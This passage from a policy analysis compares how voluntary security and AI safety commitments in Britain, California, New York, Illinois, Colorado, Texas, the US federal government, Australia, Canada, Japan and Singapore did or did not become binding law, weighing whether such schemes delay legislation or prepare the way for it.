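DCMS also considered a voluntary security label. It forecast a net benefit over ten years of £3.7 million for the label and £6.8 billion for a legal minimum. Much of the gap comes from assuming a pure selection effect, in which only manufacturers already meeting the requirements would use the label. DCMS based its estimate on the three pledges. If the label had persuaded a tenth of the other manufacturers to improve, its forecast benefit would have been much higher, though probably still far below that of the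 law.

Just before the duties began, the government surveyed manufacturers about their compliance. In DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), 19 of 33 manufacturers (58%) said they already provided a way to report security problems for all their products. When researchers checked the public information of 70 companies, they found evidence of this at only 24, about a third. The survey reached less than a tenth of the manufacturers on its list, and some refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply.

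### From safety frameworks to legal duties

In AI, the clearest case of a voluntary commitment turning into law concerns the safety frameworks that companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, in which legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough. Because the legislators named the voluntary practice, its influence on the law does not have to be inferred from similar wording. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author also pointed to the companies' voluntary commitments.

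| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes a framework | Companies that signed | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Following the framework | Promised | Required |
| Changing it | Publish the change and the reasons | The same, within 30 days |
| If risks stay above the company's thresholds | Do not develop or deploy the model | No general duty to stop |
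| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose a developer's framework states that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons. Skipping the test would risk only criticism under the Seoul commitments, but it would be illegal under SB 53, as would falsely claiming to have run it. But the developer could legally skip the test if it first rewrote the framework to promise outside testing "where practicable" and published a justification. SB 53 requires companies to keep their current promises but doesn't require them to promise much. It could even discourage specific promises, as American privacy law did with websites' privacy policies.

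The one-million-dollar penalty is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer covered by the framework duty. A lawsuit may worry developers more. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled the public and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

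SB 53 left out the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". In New York, legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that required companies to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the act for this requirement. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law closer to California's. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

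Illinois went further than California or New York. Its SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this duty starts only in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the rest of the law to those two states' laws. The audits should make it harder for developers to ignore a framework, but they won't strengthen a weak one.

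According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice because developers offer the same models in every state. The laws mostly require what leading developers had already agreed to do. That made them easier to pass, and it supports the critics who think voluntary commitments limit how much later legislation requires. But the laws also apply to developers that never signed a voluntary commitment, and a company can no longer quietly let its framework lapse.

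### Following NIST as a legal defense

A law can also leave a framework voluntary but give companies that follow it a stronger defense in court. Colorado tried this in 2024 with a law on AI used for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. The law required companies using such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They could demonstrate that care with a risk management program consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

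This would have given the imaginary lender, whose model would wrongly refuse good borrowers in one group more often than in the other, a strong reason to follow the NIST framework. Fear of a lawsuit would have been enough, even if the lender did not believe that the framework improved its model.

No company ever used the defense. Colorado repealed the law on May 14, 2026, before it took effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the required risk management program and the defenses (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). It focuses on documentation, telling people about automated decisions, and giving them certain rights. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's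 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Part of the pressure came from the federal government. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that President Trump named the Colorado law in a December 2025 order against state AI laws, and that the federal government joined xAI's suit against the law. The federal government was thus opposing a law that rewarded companies for following a framework one of its own agencies had written.

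Texas still has a defense based on NIST's work. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the legislature has not held a regular session since passing it. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and companies first get 60 days to fix the problem.

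But the Texas defense probably gives companies a weaker incentive than Colorado's would have, because the Texas law prohibits much less. Its ban on discrimination covers only systems built or used with the intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The lender's unequal error rates would not by themselves break the law, so the lender would have little need for a defense.

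### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now face licensing in practice.

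The best test of whether a scheme is voluntary is what happens to a company that declines. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a developer 15 times as much as the sales delayed by giving the government early access. Refusing makes sense only if the developer thinks it would raise the chance of a withdrawal by less than 1 in 15. After June 12, few developers could be confident of that. Even if the Commerce Department had unrelated reasons for acting against Anthropic, every developer saw that the government could take a model off the market at short notice.

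The framework is therefore voluntary in law but much less so in practice. High participation would be weak evidence that voluntary frameworks work, since the government's power over exports could explain it. Developers would still have changed their behavior, since most of those that agreed to similar access at Bletchley Park were slow to provide it when no such power backed the request.

This hardening is also unusual. SB 53 has a public text, and a company accused of breaking it can argue its case in court. But The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, by early November 2026, the administration was still refusing to release information about the federal framework. Developers therefore have to guess what would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies alike.

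### Three governments that held back

Australia came closest to a planned transition from voluntary rules to law. In September 2024 it published a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails" and, on the same day, proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI. Nine of the ten were nearly identical, so companies that followed the standard would have been preparing for the law. In October 2025 the government replaced the standard with shorter guidance. That December, in its National AI Plan, it set aside the compulsory guardrails and relied on existing laws. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing them until officials had checked existing laws for gaps.

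Australia did make its smart-device rules compulsory. Since March 4, 2026, manufacturers have had to avoid universal default passwords, accept reports of security flaws and state how long they will provide updates. A&O Shearman's *Australia* attributes these rules to the same European standards that grew out of the British code. By the time Australia made them compulsory, Britain had tried out the rules, and many manufacturers already had to follow them there. Australia had no comparable foreign trial to rely on for its AI guardrails, only an EU law whose main duties did not yet apply.

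Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022 and, in September 2023, a voluntary code meant to apply until the law took effect. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended early amid the prime minister's resignation, but the code remained in place. The next government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation. Companies that signed the code because they expected a law have since had less reason to keep their promises.

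Japan published voluntary guidelines for businesses in April 2024 and passed an AI law in May 2025. Under the law, companies must try to cooperate with government policy, but it sets no penalties of its own and leaves punishment to existing laws. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved. The government presented the law as a way to promote AI while dealing with its risks. A count of countries with AI laws would include Japan, although companies there are almost as free to ignore official advice as they were before.

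### Delay or preparation

Critics argue that voluntary schemes prevent or delay laws by letting companies show enough improvement to weaken demand for legislation, as the theory of regulatory threat predicts, and by letting ministers claim to have acted. Companies also benefit from each year without a law. Supporters answer that the schemes prepare the way for laws by showing which rules are workable, giving companies time to adapt and revealing which companies will act only if forced.

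If voluntary schemes delay or prevent laws, proposed laws should lose support after a scheme begins, and officials should cite the scheme as a reason not to legislate. If schemes prepare the way for laws, those laws should reuse measures that companies have already tried, and officials should cite what they learned from the scheme.

| Case | Voluntary scheme | First formal step toward a law | Outcome | Main reason officials gave |
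|---|---|---|---|---|
| British devices | October 2018 | May 2019 | Duties since April 2024 | Too few manufacturers had acted |
| California | Company frameworks from 2023 | January 2025 (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Voluntary reporting was uneven |
| Australian AI | September 2024 | The same day | Dropped in December 2025 | Existing laws could handle the risks |
| Canadian AI | September 2023 | June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 | None; the session ended |
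| Japanese AI | April 2024 | February 2025 | Law without penalties, May 2025 | To promote AI and manage its risks |

Britain and California fit the preparation argument well. Both legislated because voluntary action had fallen short, and both reused the content of the voluntary measures in their laws. Singapore's data protection law also followed a code that few companies had joined. The AI principles issued by Singapore's financial supervisor led to more detailed guidelines, though these are still not binding.

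Britain's voluntary period also had limits as preparation for the law. Manufacturers told DSIT that the new rules were mostly straightforward, except the requirement to state how long a product would receive security updates. Companies had also tried that guideline least while it was voluntary. Of 253 products that the consumer group Which? examined between 2019 and 2021, only four came with clear information on it. A voluntary period can't show whether a rule is workable if hardly any companies follow the rule. Manufacturers were also unsure which products the law covered and what to do with old stock, two problems that arise only once a rule is binding.

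Neither Australia nor Canada provides clear evidence that voluntary frameworks forestall law. Canada's bill came before its voluntary code and died for unrelated reasons. When Australia dropped its guardrails, officials cited other laws. They did not claim that the voluntary standard had worked, and surveyed companies' practices had barely changed, so that claim would have been hard to defend. But governments that want to avoid legislating seldom give their own voluntary schemes as the excuse, and Australia had published new guidance only weeks earlier, which it could point to when criticized. Companies' submissions to consultations would be better evidence. If companies that followed the standard argued that it made a law unnecessary, the scheme probably helped to delay one.

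Colorado shows the risk of skipping the voluntary stage. In 2024 it enacted broad duties that few companies had tried to meet, then replaced them before they took effect. Political opposition explains much of the reversal, and a trial period would not have removed it. But evidence that companies could meet the duties at a reasonable cost would have helped the law's defenders.

Every case in this comparison involves a bill or a formal proposal, so the comparison would miss a voluntary scheme so reassuring that nobody ever drafted a law. Singapore has had an AI framework since January 2019 and still has no general AI law. This could mean that the framework and existing laws are enough, that the government is still learning, or that the framework has removed the pressure to legislate. Britain began its consultation with a count of the manufacturers that were not following its code. Without a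 similar count, Singapore's government would find it hard to tell which explanation is right.
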